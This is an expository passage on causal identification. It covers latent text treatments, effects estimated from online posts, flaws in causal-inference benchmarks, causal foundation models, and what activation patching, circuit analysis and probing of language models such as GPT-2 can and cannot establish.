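Politeness adds 2 points, and the explanations account for the other 8. A different rewriting model that added an explanation only 10% of the time would raise satisfaction by 3 points. The experiment identifies the effect of using one particular rewriter, which may be all the company needs, but not the effect of politeness. A manager who relied on this result to train staff to say "please" would see a smaller gain than expected.

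Christian Fong and Justin Grimmer analyse this situation in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2023). A *latent treatment* is a property that readers can find in a text but researchers can't assign directly, such as politeness or an attack on a political candidate. They show that randomly assigning whole texts isn't enough to identify the effect of such a property, because other properties of the texts can confound it. To make the assumption of no confounding more plausible, they suggest measuring and adjusting for those other properties and using many versions of each text. In the example, the company could write all four kinds of reply in the table and assign them at random.

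This works for explanations, but some properties can't be changed separately. "I'm sorry, we should have warned you" is polite partly because it admits fault. A version without the admission would be less polite, so there may be no reply that differs only in politeness. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection applies here too, though less is at stake.

In observational text, the treatment itself can be defined in more than one way. Reid Pryzant and others (2021) studied whether polite complaints get faster responses, and defined the treatment as the writer's intention to be polite. They had only a classifier's predictions of politeness, so they also had to account for its errors. A company could instead study the effect of the politeness that readers perceive, which is a different estimand if readers miss what the writer intended.

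Some researchers try to satisfy the assumptions by asking a language model to meet them. *Eliciting Causal Abilities in Large Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) studies which features of a prompt help a model solve problems. In one example, GPT-4o mini named eight features, including directness, tone and conciseness, and rewrote ten instructions to vary each feature, which made 90 instructions in all. The paper states ignorability, positivity and consistency as assumptions. The features had to be described in detail and "without version bias" to satisfy consistency, and had to be independent of each other to satisfy ignorability.

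Such a request can't guarantee the result, because a model that makes an instruction more direct will probably also make it shorter. The team's plots show that other features were distributed somewhat differently in more and less direct instructions, though the team judged the overlap sufficient. They tried to correct the imbalance with propensity score matching but dropped this step because it produced worse prompts. Better prompts are a reasonable engineering goal, but they aren't evidence that directness caused the improvement.

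### Effects estimated from online posts

Text can also be the place where researchers look up who got which treatment. Dhawan, Cotta and colleagues (2024), in *End-To-End Causal Effect Estimation from Unstructured Natural Language Data*, estimate the effects of drugs from what people write about them online. Their method, NATURAL, has three main steps:

1. Filter the posts, partly with a language model, to keep those that mention a treatment and an outcome of interest and could come from someone eligible for the study.
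2. Have the language model estimate how likely each combination of patient characteristics, treatment and outcome is, given the post.
3. Put these probabilities into a standard estimator such as inverse probability weighting. If the model thinks there is a 70% chance that the writer took the drug and improved, the post counts as 0.7 of such a patient.

The paper sets out four assumptions. Exchangeability and positivity are the usual ones, and Dhawan and colleagues say that a subject expert must vouch for them. The other two are that the posts are a random sample of reports from the population under study, and that researchers have access to the true probabilities in the second step. Dhawan and colleagues hope that a good language model approximates these probabilities.

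The paper assumes consistency when it writes the observed outcome as $Y = TY(1)+(1-T)Y(0)$, where $T$ is treatment, but doesn't list it among the four assumptions. Consistency could easily fail for posts about a drug, because "I tried it and it helped" could refer to one dose or six months of doses, while a trial's protocol fixes the dose and the duration.

Dhawan and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, two of them synthetic and four made from Reddit posts about migraine and diabetes. All the estimates came within 3 percentage points of the results of randomised trials. This close agreement suggests that neither confounding nor differences between versions of the treatment biased these estimates much. But errors in opposite directions can cancel, and four comparisons with real posts are too few to rule this out. If a drug had no trial, researchers could not check the estimate this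 way. They could at least add the dose and duration to the filter, which would leave fewer posts but make it clearer which treatment the estimate is about.

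## Why benchmark scores do not show that an effect is identified

When there is no trial to compare with, developers usually test a method for estimating effects on a benchmark, a shared set of problems with known answers. A good score does not show that the method will estimate effects reliably on new data. Good scores on prediction tasks, however, often do carry over to new data. If a model trained on some of the hospital's records predicts deaths accurately in the rest, it will probably do so for similar patients next month.

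Held-out records can't be used to check an individual effect, because they contain only one of each patient's two potential outcomes. Researchers can estimate the missing effect with another model and use that estimate as a stand-in, but Yu and Sun (2024) warn in *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?* that a method may then score well only because it shares that model's assumptions.

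Most benchmarks therefore use simulated outcomes. Their creators wrote the formulas that generate the outcomes, so they know both outcomes for every unit. They also usually give the method every variable that affects both treatment and outcome. Exchangeability then holds by construction, and the score measures how well the method estimates an effect that is already identified. The score is a validation metric, like the ones Lin and Liu found in interpretability papers in place of identification arguments.

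### The infant health benchmark

The most popular benchmark for effects that vary between people comes from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), a randomised experiment that provided specialist child care to premature infants with low birth weight. In 2011 Jennifer Hill published a version that imitates an observational study. She removed the treated infants with nonwhite mothers, which left 139 treated and 608 untreated infants, and kept 25 of their real characteristics. She then simulated their outcomes. In the version that became standard, an infant with characteristics $x$ has the average outcomes

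$$\mu_0(x) = \exp\big((x+A)\beta\big), \qquad \mu_1(x) = x\beta - \omega$$

without and with treatment. The weights $\beta$ are random, $A$ is a fixed offset, and $\omega$ makes the average effect on treated infants equal 4.

An earlier study had reported an average error on this benchmark of 0.88 for a neural network called TARNet and 3.8 for a causal forest. In *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, Curth, Svensson and colleagues (2021) traced much of this gap to the benchmark's two outcome formulas. (CATE, the conditional average treatment effect, is the average effect among people with the same measured characteristics.) TARNet predicts both outcomes and subtracts one from the other, while a causal forest estimates the effect directly. Direct estimation has an advantage when the effect is simpler than the outcomes, but here the effect is the difference between a straight line and an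 exponential curve, which is no simpler than either. Forests also fit the exponential badly where it is steepest.

Curth and colleagues then added $\mu_0(x)$ to the treated outcome, which made the effect the linear function $x\beta-\omega$. The causal forest now did best throughout. The infants, their treatments and the reasons the effect is identified had not changed, so the original ranking depended heavily on which method suited the outcome formulas.

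The usual way of averaging errors also distorted the comparison. Across 100 simulated versions of the data, the standard deviation of the true effects ranged from 0.04 to 51.51, and the versions with the widest spread dominated the average. For example, a method with an error of 1 in 99 versions and 100 in the last would average 1.99. It would look worse than a method with an error of 1.5 in every version, even though it was more accurate in 99 of them. The extreme versions were also the least realistic, since they implied that child care greatly harmed some infants, which does not fit the results of the real experiment.

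A benchmark from a 2016 competition has a different bias. *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (Curth and van der Schaar, 2021) found that the benchmark's creators had turned 27 count variables into yes-or-no variables before simulating the outcomes. Decision trees make such splits naturally, but neural networks had trouble learning them and improved substantially when given the converted variables.

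Researchers still use both benchmarks. *Rank-Learner* (2026) added tests on them at reviewers' suggestion. However, it rescaled the scores within each simulated version, which keeps extreme versions from dominating the results.

### Sorting variables by variance

Developers usually test causal discovery algorithms, which draw graphs of what affects what, on simulated data. They draw a random graph, give each arrow a random strength, and generate the data from it. If the only arrow into $B$ comes from $A$ and has strength $w$, then

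$$B = wA + N_B, \qquad \text{Var}(B) = w^2\,\text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(N_B),$$

where $N_B$ is random noise.

$B$ has a larger variance than $A$ whenever $w$ is above 1 or below −1, and often when it is not, because $B$ has its own noise. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, pointed out that this difference in variance can reveal the direction of the arrow. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, has arrows that never form a loop.) Strengths are commonly drawn evenly from 0.5 to 2 and from −2 to −0.5, so $w^2$ exceeds 1 two-thirds of the time. When nothing in the graph affects $A$, $B$ has the larger variance over 93% of the time at typical noise levels. Variance then tends to increase further along the graph.

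Reisach and colleagues defined *varsortability* as the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. A value of 0.5 means that variance gives no information about causal order. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their simulations but 0.57 in a real dataset on protein signalling.

They also wrote a deliberately simple algorithm that sorts the variables by variance and then regresses each one on those before it, dropping weak links. It matched two leading algorithms, NOTEARS and GOLEM, on the simulated data. When they rescaled every variable to have the same variance, NOTEARS and one version of GOLEM performed far worse. Another version of GOLEM improved but still failed to recover the true graph.

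Variance is no such clue in real data, because it depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose $A$ is a length with a variance of 1 in metres and $B$ has a variance of 3.25. Recording $A$ in centimetres raises its variance to 10,000, and sorting by variance would then reverse the arrow. With normally distributed noise of unknown size, data on $A$ and $B$ alone can't identify the direction. The developers made it recoverable in the simulations through their choice of arrow strengths, an assumption they had not intended to make.

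Rescaling the variables doesn't completely solve the problem. In a chain of four variables where each equals the previous one plus noise with a variance of 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the correlations between neighbours are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87. Rescaling makes the variances equal but doesn't change the correlations, so an algorithm could still guess the chain's direction from the rising correlations. Reisach and colleagues showed that such a rule does better than chance, and they recommended that future benchmarks report varsortability and include the sorting algorithm for comparison.

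### Benchmarks with more real data

Some later benchmarks replace handwritten formulas with models fitted to real data. RealCause, introduced in 2020, trains a generative model on a real dataset and draws new outcomes from it. In *Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments for Broader Adoption*, Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) found that RealCause's results were unstable. On one version of the infant data, where the true average effect is 4.02, they reproduced the published error of 0.17. With 20 random seeds, the average error was 0.38 and the worst was 1.77. Across 100 versions of the data with a single seed, the average was 0.95 and the worst was 9.45. The ranking of the tested methods also changed.

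Yu and Sun avoided simulated outcomes by starting from randomised trials. They drew biased samples to imitate observational data, trained 16 methods on them, and scored the estimates on the full trials. The true effect $\tau$ for each kind of person is still unknown, but the mean squared error of an estimate $\hat\tau$ splits into

$$E[(\tau-\hat\tau)^2] = E[\tau^2] + E[\hat\tau^2] - 2E[\tau\hat\tau].$$

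The term $E[\tau^2]$ is the same for every method, so it can't affect their ranking. The other two terms can be estimated from the trial data. If a coin toss decided who was treated, counting each treated person's outcome as $2Y$ and each untreated person's as $-2Y$ gives values that average to $\tau$ among people of the same kind, and these can replace $\tau$ in the last term. A method that always predicts no effect scores zero on these two terms, so any method with a positive score does worse than predicting no effect for everyone.

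Across 43,200 samples from 12 datasets, 62% of the estimates were worse than predicting no effect. Where at least one estimate beat that prediction, 80% were still worse than assuming the same effect for everyone. Part of the reason may be that predicting no effect is hard to beat when effects are small. Yu and Sun assumed no unmeasured confounding, so the methods performed poorly even when identification was taken for granted.

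### The case for synthetic experiments

Poinsot and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but argue that synthetic experiments are necessary because no real dataset can test answers to counterfactual questions. Simulations also let researchers change one thing at a time, such as the strength of a confounder, and see how a method responds. Results from a few real datasets, mostly from biology and the social sciences, may reflect peculiarities of those datasets.

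Poinsot and colleagues want researchers to state five things about any synthetic experiment: the causal models it covers, the causal questions, the training data, the algorithm that generates the examples, and how often that algorithm produces each kind of example. Developers might have noticed the pattern in the variances sooner if they had routinely examined the last of these. Poinsot and colleagues also want tests in which a method's assumptions fail. They ran one on CausalNF, a method for answering counterfactual questions, using two simulated worlds that produce identical observational data but different counterfactuals. CausalNF consistently learned the same one of the two worlds and made large errors when the other was true.

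Their argument is a convincing case for studying how methods behave under known conditions. A simulation can show that a method works when exchangeability holds, and how badly it fails when a confounder of a certain strength is missing. But it can't show whether a confounder is missing from a particular hospital's records, because that depends on the hospital. Poinsot and colleagues themselves say that synthetic data can't capture "unknown unknowns" and that researchers need real experiments too.

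### Models trained on simulated problems

Causal foundation models use simulations for training as well as testing. An ordinary method has to be fitted to each new dataset, but a causal foundation model is a neural network that reads the whole dataset as input and returns an estimate in one pass. Stith and colleagues describe how developers train one:

1. Draw a random causal model, with its graph, equations and noise.
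2. Generate an observational dataset from it.
3. Simulate the treatments as interventions in the same causal model to get the true effect.
4. Show the network only the observational dataset, and adjust its parameters so that it gives the true effect a higher probability.

After training on many such problems, the network approximates Bayesian inference. The mix of simulated problems acts as the *prior*, the set of possible worlds and their probabilities before anyone sees the data. The identification assumptions are part of this prior.

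| Model | Assumptions in its training problems |
|---|---|
| CausalPFN | All four assumptions behind the adjustment formula hold. |
| Do-PFN | Some problems have hidden confounders, so different effects can produce the same data. |
| CausalFM | Three separate models cover measured confounders, an instrumental variable, and a measured intermediate step that carries the whole effect. |

Stith and colleagues tested all three on RealCause versions of data about a job-training programme. CausalPFN came close to the best conventional method at estimating how the effect varied between people, and took a median of 18 seconds, compared with about half an hour to tune and train the conventional method. Its error in the average effect was 17% in one dataset and 24% in the other. But the simulated outcomes depend only on measured variables, so exchangeability holds in this benchmark, as it does in CausalPFN's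 training problems. The result is a good reason to use the model when exchangeability holds, but it doesn't show whether exchangeability holds in a real dataset.

The data usually can't reveal a hidden confounder to such a model either. Recall the two hospitals whose records match when severity is missing. Call the one where treatment lowers the death rate by 10 points $W_1$, the one where it raises the rate by 8 $W_2$, and the records $D$. Bayes' rule gives

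$$\frac{P(W_1\mid D)}{P(W_2\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid W_1)}{P(D\mid W_2)}\times\frac{P(W_1)}{P(W_2)}.$$

The records are equally likely in both worlds, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. If these were the only two possibilities and 10% of the training problems were like $W_1$, the average estimate would be 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2 points, however many patients the records covered. If the prior left out $W_1$, as CausalPFN's would, more records would only make the model more confident in the wrong answer of +8.

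Do-PFN's training data included hidden confounders so that its predictions would be more uncertain in such cases. This is safer, but the amount of uncertainty depends on how common and strong the confounders were in training. The same caution applies to FoundCause, a causal discovery model that outputs a probability that two variables share a hidden cause. With only two columns of data, that probability has to come largely from patterns in the simulated training problems, and those patterns may be no more reliable in real data than the variances were.

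In *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that comes closer to testing these limits. They simulated each world once, then varied which variables they gave each method. Most methods made much larger errors when the confounder was hidden. In another test, they reversed the direction in which the confounder affected the outcome. This left the true effect unchanged, but CausalPFN's estimates changed considerably. When they doubled the true effect, by contrast, Do-PFN's estimates tracked the change poorly.

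### Checks that bear on identification

A randomised comparison is the most direct check, and the job-training data come from one. In 1986 Robert LaLonde replaced the control group of a randomised experiment with people from national surveys and checked whether economists' methods could still recover the experimental result. They could fail because the survey respondents might differ from the trainees in ways nobody had recorded. The modern benchmark, RealCause, rules out this source of failure when it simulates the outcomes, so it no longer tests whether methods can cope with it. Gordon and colleagues analysed advertising experiments with real outcomes, and adjusting for thousands of features usually failed to recover the experimental results.

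A company can run a similar check by giving discounts to a small, random share of customers and comparing the measured effect with the estimate from its ordinary records. If the two estimates agree, that supports using the method for that decision and similar ones, but less so once the sales team changes how it chooses who gets a discount.

When researchers can't randomise, they can run a placebo test on a *negative control outcome*, one that the treatment can't have affected but that the suspected confounder probably did. Suppose the hospital also recorded who had an emergency admission in the month before treatment, and that 60% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones had one. If doctors favoured severe cases, 52% of treated patients and 28% of untreated patients would have had an emergency admission, and that 24-point gap would show that the groups were not comparable. If doctors tossed a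 coin, the figure would be 40% in both groups. Researchers could therefore use the admission records to tell the two hospitals apart, which they could not do from the death records.

A gap on a negative control doesn't show how large the bias in the death rates is, because severity may affect admissions and deaths by different amounts. The absence of a gap is reassuring only if the confounder in question also affects the control. Earlier admissions would be little help in detecting a difference in how well patients follow instructions at home, for example.

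Jung and colleagues used the same idea to test estimation methods. They took data from an HIV drug trial and two experiments that offered bonuses to unemployed people who found work. They then used each method to estimate the treatment's effect on something measured before treatment began, such as earlier earnings, where the true effect is zero for everyone. Because the treatments were randomised, this tests whether a method produces false effects from noise, but not how well it handles confounding.

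CausalFM had the lowest or second-lowest error in all three trials. But on the job-training benchmark, where the true effect was not zero, Stith and colleagues found that it missed about 95% of the average effect, apparently because it shrinks its estimates towards zero. A method that always estimated zero effect would get a perfect score on negative controls, so researchers also need to test methods against a randomised comparison in which the treatment worked.

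## What interventions on a network's components establish

Researchers who study the inside of a neural network do not need randomised comparisons or negative controls, because they can rerun the network on the same input with one internal value changed. This does not necessarily solve the identification problem, although it seems to. In their textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write as if it does, recommending activation patching for "moving from speculative interpretation to rigorous causal proof".

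### Why a network seems to pose no identification problem

All four assumptions behind the adjustment formula seem to hold automatically. The runs with and without the intervention have the same input and weights, so they differ only in the replaced value (exchangeability). A researcher can write any number into any component (positivity). One run doesn't affect the next, because the weights stay fixed (no interference). The treatment is an exact list of numbers in an exact place (well-defined intervention). Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that the output is deterministic for a fixed input and a fixed intervention, so subtracting one run's output from the other's gives the effect, apart from small rounding differences between runs.

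This argument is right about one estimand, the average effect of a stated replacement on a stated set of prompts. That effect is identified with a certainty that no study of hospital records offers. Joshi and colleagues accept, for example, that researchers can change an internal value and show that this affects how often a model refuses requests under the tested conditions. They deny that this evidence shows either that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new kinds of prompt.

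Papers about circuits often claim more than the average effect. They may say that a component is necessary for a behaviour, that a circuit is the only one responsible for it, that the circuit works the same way on other inputs, or that the effects of several components add up. Each of these claims needs further evidence.

### Patching the indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gives every possible next word a score called a logit. On average, the logit for the right name was 3.56 higher than the logit for the wrong one, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

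The team concentrated on the model's 144 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Activation patching measures the effect of one head as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John".
2. Run it on a sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Luke gave a drink to", and save the head's output.
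3. Run the original sentence again with the saved output in place of the head's usual one, and let the later parts of the model recalculate.
4. Record how far the logit difference falls, and average this over many pairs of sentences.

Wang and colleagues mostly used a refinement called *path patching*, in which the replacement reaches only selected parts of the model. They started with the heads that directly affect the output, then looked for the heads that influence those, and so on back towards the input.

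In this way, Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads, in seven groups, that GPT-2 small uses to find the right name. Three of the groups detect that "John" has already occurred. Their signal goes to the *S-Inhibition* heads, which reduce the attention that the *Name Mover* heads give to "John". The Name Movers then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. When the outputs of all the other heads were replaced with averages, the 26 heads still produced 87% of the original logit difference between the two names.

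### Sufficiency and necessity

A researcher can patch in either direction, *removing* a head's contribution by putting its output from the three-name sentence into the original run, or *restoring* it by putting its original output into the three-name run. The head is sufficient in that setting if restoring its contribution brings the behaviour back, and necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour. A head can meet one condition but not the other, as a case with two heads shows.

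| How heads A and B work | Restore A alone | Remove A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | Behaviour returns | Behaviour continues |
| Both are needed | Behaviour stays absent | Behaviour stops |

GPT-2 small contains heads of both kinds. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) used patching to remove and restore each of the 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Restoring one Name Mover raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head, but removing it lowered the difference by only 0.294. By contrast, all nine heads that detect the repeated name were among the 26 most important when the team removed heads one at a time, but only one was when the team restored them. Detecting the repetition helps only if the later heads are also working.

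Wang and colleagues had already found that the Name Movers are not strictly necessary. They expected the model to fail when they removed all three at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they called Backup Name Movers, had taken over the task. The team suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, had produced this redundancy.

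Backup heads make a small patching effect hard to interpret because their effects can change when other heads are removed. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) takes an effect near zero to mean that the component is "not on a causal path" between the changed input and the changed output. But removing one backup head lowers the logit difference by only 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after the Name Mover heads are removed. Another backup head lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raises it by 0.24 without the Name Movers. A search that discards heads with little or no individual benefit in the intact model would miss both.

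*PatchLens* (2026) makes a more careful claim about patches that succeed. It calls the patched value sufficient to produce the behaviour "in the target context", which leaves open whether the model could produce it without that value.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

If a model contains two identical circuits that can each do the whole task, either one alone reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly, so a researcher who finds one has no sign that she has missed the other. Wang and colleagues use this example to explain why they also tested for *completeness*. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike.

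Their circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. They could not try every set, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

How well a circuit reproduces the behaviour is weak evidence that it is the right one. The team also built a simpler circuit without the backup heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, so a researcher using only this score would have chosen the less complete explanation. In Asiaee's experiments on the same task, five circuits with 3 to 13 heads each recovered 96% to 97% of the behaviour.

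Maxime Méloux and others (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and some circuits that fitted more than one interpretation. Larger networks have too many candidates to list. A claim to have found "the circuit" therefore needs an argument against the alternatives as well as a high score.

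### When effects do not add up

Researchers usually patch one component at a time and combine the results into an account of the whole circuit. Suppose two internal values, $a$ and $b$, both start at zero, and changing $a$ does not change $b$. One mechanism computes $y = a + b$, and another computes $y = a + b + 5ab$.

| Values after the change | $y = a + b$ | $y = a + b + 5ab$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a=1$, $b=0$ | 1 | 1 |
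| $a=0$, $b=1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $a=1$, $b=1$ | 2 | 7 |

The two mechanisms give the same output when only one value is changed, whatever the size of the change, because $5ab$ is zero unless both values have moved. Repeating these single-value changes with more prompts or more runs would not distinguish the mechanisms. The effect of $b$ is 1 in both when $a$ is 0, but it is 6 in the second mechanism when $a$ is 1.

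A researcher who changes one component at a time can also miss an interaction between $a$ and $b$ when $b$ responds to $a$. If $b$ normally equals $2a$, the term $5a(b-2a)$ is zero when she changes $a$ and lets $b$ follow, and also when she changes $b$ and leaves $a$ at zero.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculated how much changing one component at a time cannot determine if each value depends linearly on earlier ones. They considered all polynomial formulas up to the third degree. With two components, such a formula has ten coefficients, and single changes fix only seven combinations of them, leaving three dimensions (30.0%) undetermined. With five components, 40 of 56 dimensions (71.4%) are undetermined.

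Those shares don't carry over to real networks, whose links are rarely linear. Single changes can miss only terms of the fifth degree or higher if the link between two components rescales values in the way language models commonly do, and no polynomial terms if the link is a softmax, the function that sets attention weights. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and found that single changes always gave some evidence of any third-degree formula, though it was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the interaction that single changes were most likely to miss had an effect over ten times larger, in mean square, when both components changed together.

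This tells researchers whether they could detect an interaction, not whether there is one. To find out, Kadu and colleagues ran the combinations that single patching leaves out. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the logit difference when an S-Inhibition head has output $u$ and a Name Mover has output $v$, with 0 standing for each head's usual output. They calculated

$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0),$$

which is how much the Name Mover's effect changes when the S-Inhibition head changes. With both values set to 1 in the example above, $T$ is 0 for the first mechanism and 5 for the second.

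In GPT-2 small, the Name Mover's effect stayed largely the same across the tested combinations. In the median run, its root-mean-square change was 2.62% of its typical size. The largest change for any single combination in a run had a median of 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small change in all eight sentence templates, although the team had chosen the thresholds for those criteria after seeing the first results.

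S-Inhibition heads are supposed to affect the Name Mover mainly by changing its output, but Kadu and colleagues set that output themselves, so their test leaves out this route. They also treat the finding as exploratory. They had planned a comparison with heads that have no known role in the task, but most of those heads' interactions were too small to separate clearly from rounding noise.

Still, the result is encouraging for people who reuse single-head measurements, and it gives them a practical way to check. Running the missing combinations also worked much better than predicting them. A third-degree formula fitted to the single changes predicted $T$ with a median error of 7.45, while guessing zero gave an error of 0.010.

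Effects add up much less well across large groups of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and removing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. If these effects were additive, removing all 144 would lower it by 6.19, but it fell by only 3.68, less than after removing the circuit alone. The heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is removed. This doesn't contradict the result of Kadu and colleagues, who changed two heads at a time and fixed the output of the second.

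### Internal states that no input produces

A researcher can create a missing case in a network by setting a component to the value she needs, which she can't do with a hospital's records. The effect of forcing that value is therefore identified. The positivity problem returns when she uses this effect to explain how the network handles ordinary inputs, because there may be no ordinary input that puts the network in that state.

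Common forms of patching can put a network in a state that no input would produce. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention heads with averages over many sentences, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that no input produces such an average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, warns that even a value from a real input may be incompatible with the rest of a run on another input.

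Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how such a state can mislead researchers who patch only part of a component. Their example is a network that uses three internal values to return its input. In the table, the patch takes the sum of $h_1$ and $h_2$ from a run on input 5, then raises both values equally in a run on input 1 so that they add up to that sum.

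| | Weight in the output | Input 1 | Input 5 | Input 1 after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| $h_2$ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| $h_3$ | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Output | | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The patch changes the output from 1 to 5 without changing $h_3$, which the network normally relies on. It does so through $h_2$, a *dormant pathway* that can influence the output but is normally zero for every input. The patch makes $h_2$ nonzero using the difference in $h_1$ between inputs, although $h_1$ itself has no influence on the output. The changed output therefore doesn't show that the researcher has found where the network stores its input.

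Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and found a case of it in the indirect-object task. A pattern in one layer of neurons seemed to carry information about the positions of the names, although that layer contributed almost nothing to the circuit. They do not reject this kind of patching altogether. In another part of the model, they found a pattern that carried the same information and held up in further experiments.

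Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that these cases are simply facts about how networks represent information. They criticise the test that Makelov and colleagues use to detect illusions, which strips out the part of a pattern that later layers ignore and then repeats the patch. When Wu and colleagues apply this test to $h_3$ alone, plainly the right answer in the example, the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects it. (The shortfall disappears if one rescales the stripped pattern to its original length. But then the misleading pattern also gives 5, so the test still can't tell them apart.)

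They also consider the evidence from the real model weak. Patching the suspect patterns made the model switch to the other name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured the change in the logit difference, which can be large even when the model's answer stays the same.

The reply makes a good case against the test, but it doesn't remove the underlying problem. Wu and colleagues say that researchers should study the states a network's inputs can produce if they want to know how it computes, and they believe that patching stays within those states by construction. That is true if a researcher replaces all three values in the example, which gives (5, 0, 5), but the partial patch gives (3, 2, 1), which no input produces. Whether or not researchers call the result an illusion, they can look for this problem by comparing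 patched states with a record of ordinary ones.

Researchers had used a form of patching to trace where a model stores a fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and then edited the weights there. In 2023, Peter Hase and others found that the tracing results did not predict which layer would be best to edit, and that edits could succeed in layers where the fact did not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues argue that an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, which may explain these findings. A successful edit therefore shows that changing certain weights can change the answer, but not that those weights held the fact beforehand.

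### How results depend on the prompts

"Removing a head" is a treatment with several versions, because a researcher can set the head's output to zero, to an average, or to its value on another sentence. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names, removing a head called L5H5, which helps detect the repeated name, had the second-largest effect of all 144 heads. When they used sentences with the original two names swapped, it dropped out of the top 26. Both rankings are correct, but they measure the effects of different replacements. The swapped sentences still contain a repeated name, so replacing the head's output with its value on them removes little of the information it provides.

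According to *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), Heimersheim and Nanda advise treating a patching result as evidence about one specified set-up, not as a complete explanation of a model's algorithm.

Asiaee offers a statistical remedy for part of the problem. Researchers often test a few thousand prompts, check the results as they come in, and report an average without a margin of error. Under Asiaee's method, they first state which prompts and interventions the average covers, then calculate a confidence interval that stays valid however often they check the results and whenever they stop. With this method, 102 sentence pairs were enough to certify that a 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the indirect-object behaviour on average.

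The certificate covers only the stated prompts and interventions. Asiaee also tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits, swapping some of their internal values with those from another image. One version gave the same answer as the original network in 99% of tests when each value had a 10% chance of a swap, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee says the method solves estimation, not identification. A circuit of three heads earned the same 90% certificate after 110 pairs, so certification can't show which circuit is right.

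*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends combining evidence that restoring the circuit brings the behaviour back, that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour, that a simpler replacement preserves it, and that the results hold on new examples. Wang and colleagues also used their circuit to predict a failure. The circuit finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, so they reasoned that repeating the right name as well should cause errors. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, the model preferred "John" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%.

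The successful prediction is good evidence that the model relies on detecting repetition, although the team admits that someone could have thought of the trick without knowing the circuit. The original analysis also does not cover how the S-Inhibition heads behaved on the new sentences, where they responded to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John".

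## From components to concepts in neural networks

Many interpretability papers go beyond describing what a network's components do and claim that something inside a model, usually a *direction*, is its representation of honesty, refusal or deception. For a given input, the values in one layer form a list of numbers $h$. A direction is another list $v$ of the same length, and the dot product $v\cdot h$ measures how far the layer's values extend along $v$. Calling $v$ the model's refusal direction means claiming that the model uses this number to determine whether it refuses, and that changing the number changes refusal and little else.

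### From decoding refusal to computing with it

Suppose a chatbot refuses 450 of 500 harmful requests and 50 of 500 harmless ones. A researcher trains a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads one layer's values, and it predicts refusals with 90% accuracy. Joshi and colleagues, who use refusal as their running example, hold that such a result shows only that refusal can be decoded from the layer. A direction that tracks only whether a request is harmful would also be 90% accurate, because the chatbot refused 450 of the harmful requests and answered 450 of the harmless ones.

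A probe's high accuracy can also come from the probe itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed that probes can learn randomly assigned labels that have nothing to do with the model. Yanai Elazar and others later found that a probe's accuracy on a property is not correlated with how much the model relies on that property.

The researcher can get stronger evidence by changing the layer's values along the direction and rerunning the requests. If the model then refuses more often, the experiment identifies an effect on refusal for the tested requests, with the same limits as patching a single component. But the direction might represent danger rather than refusal, in which case the model refuses more often because the change makes every request look dangerous to it.

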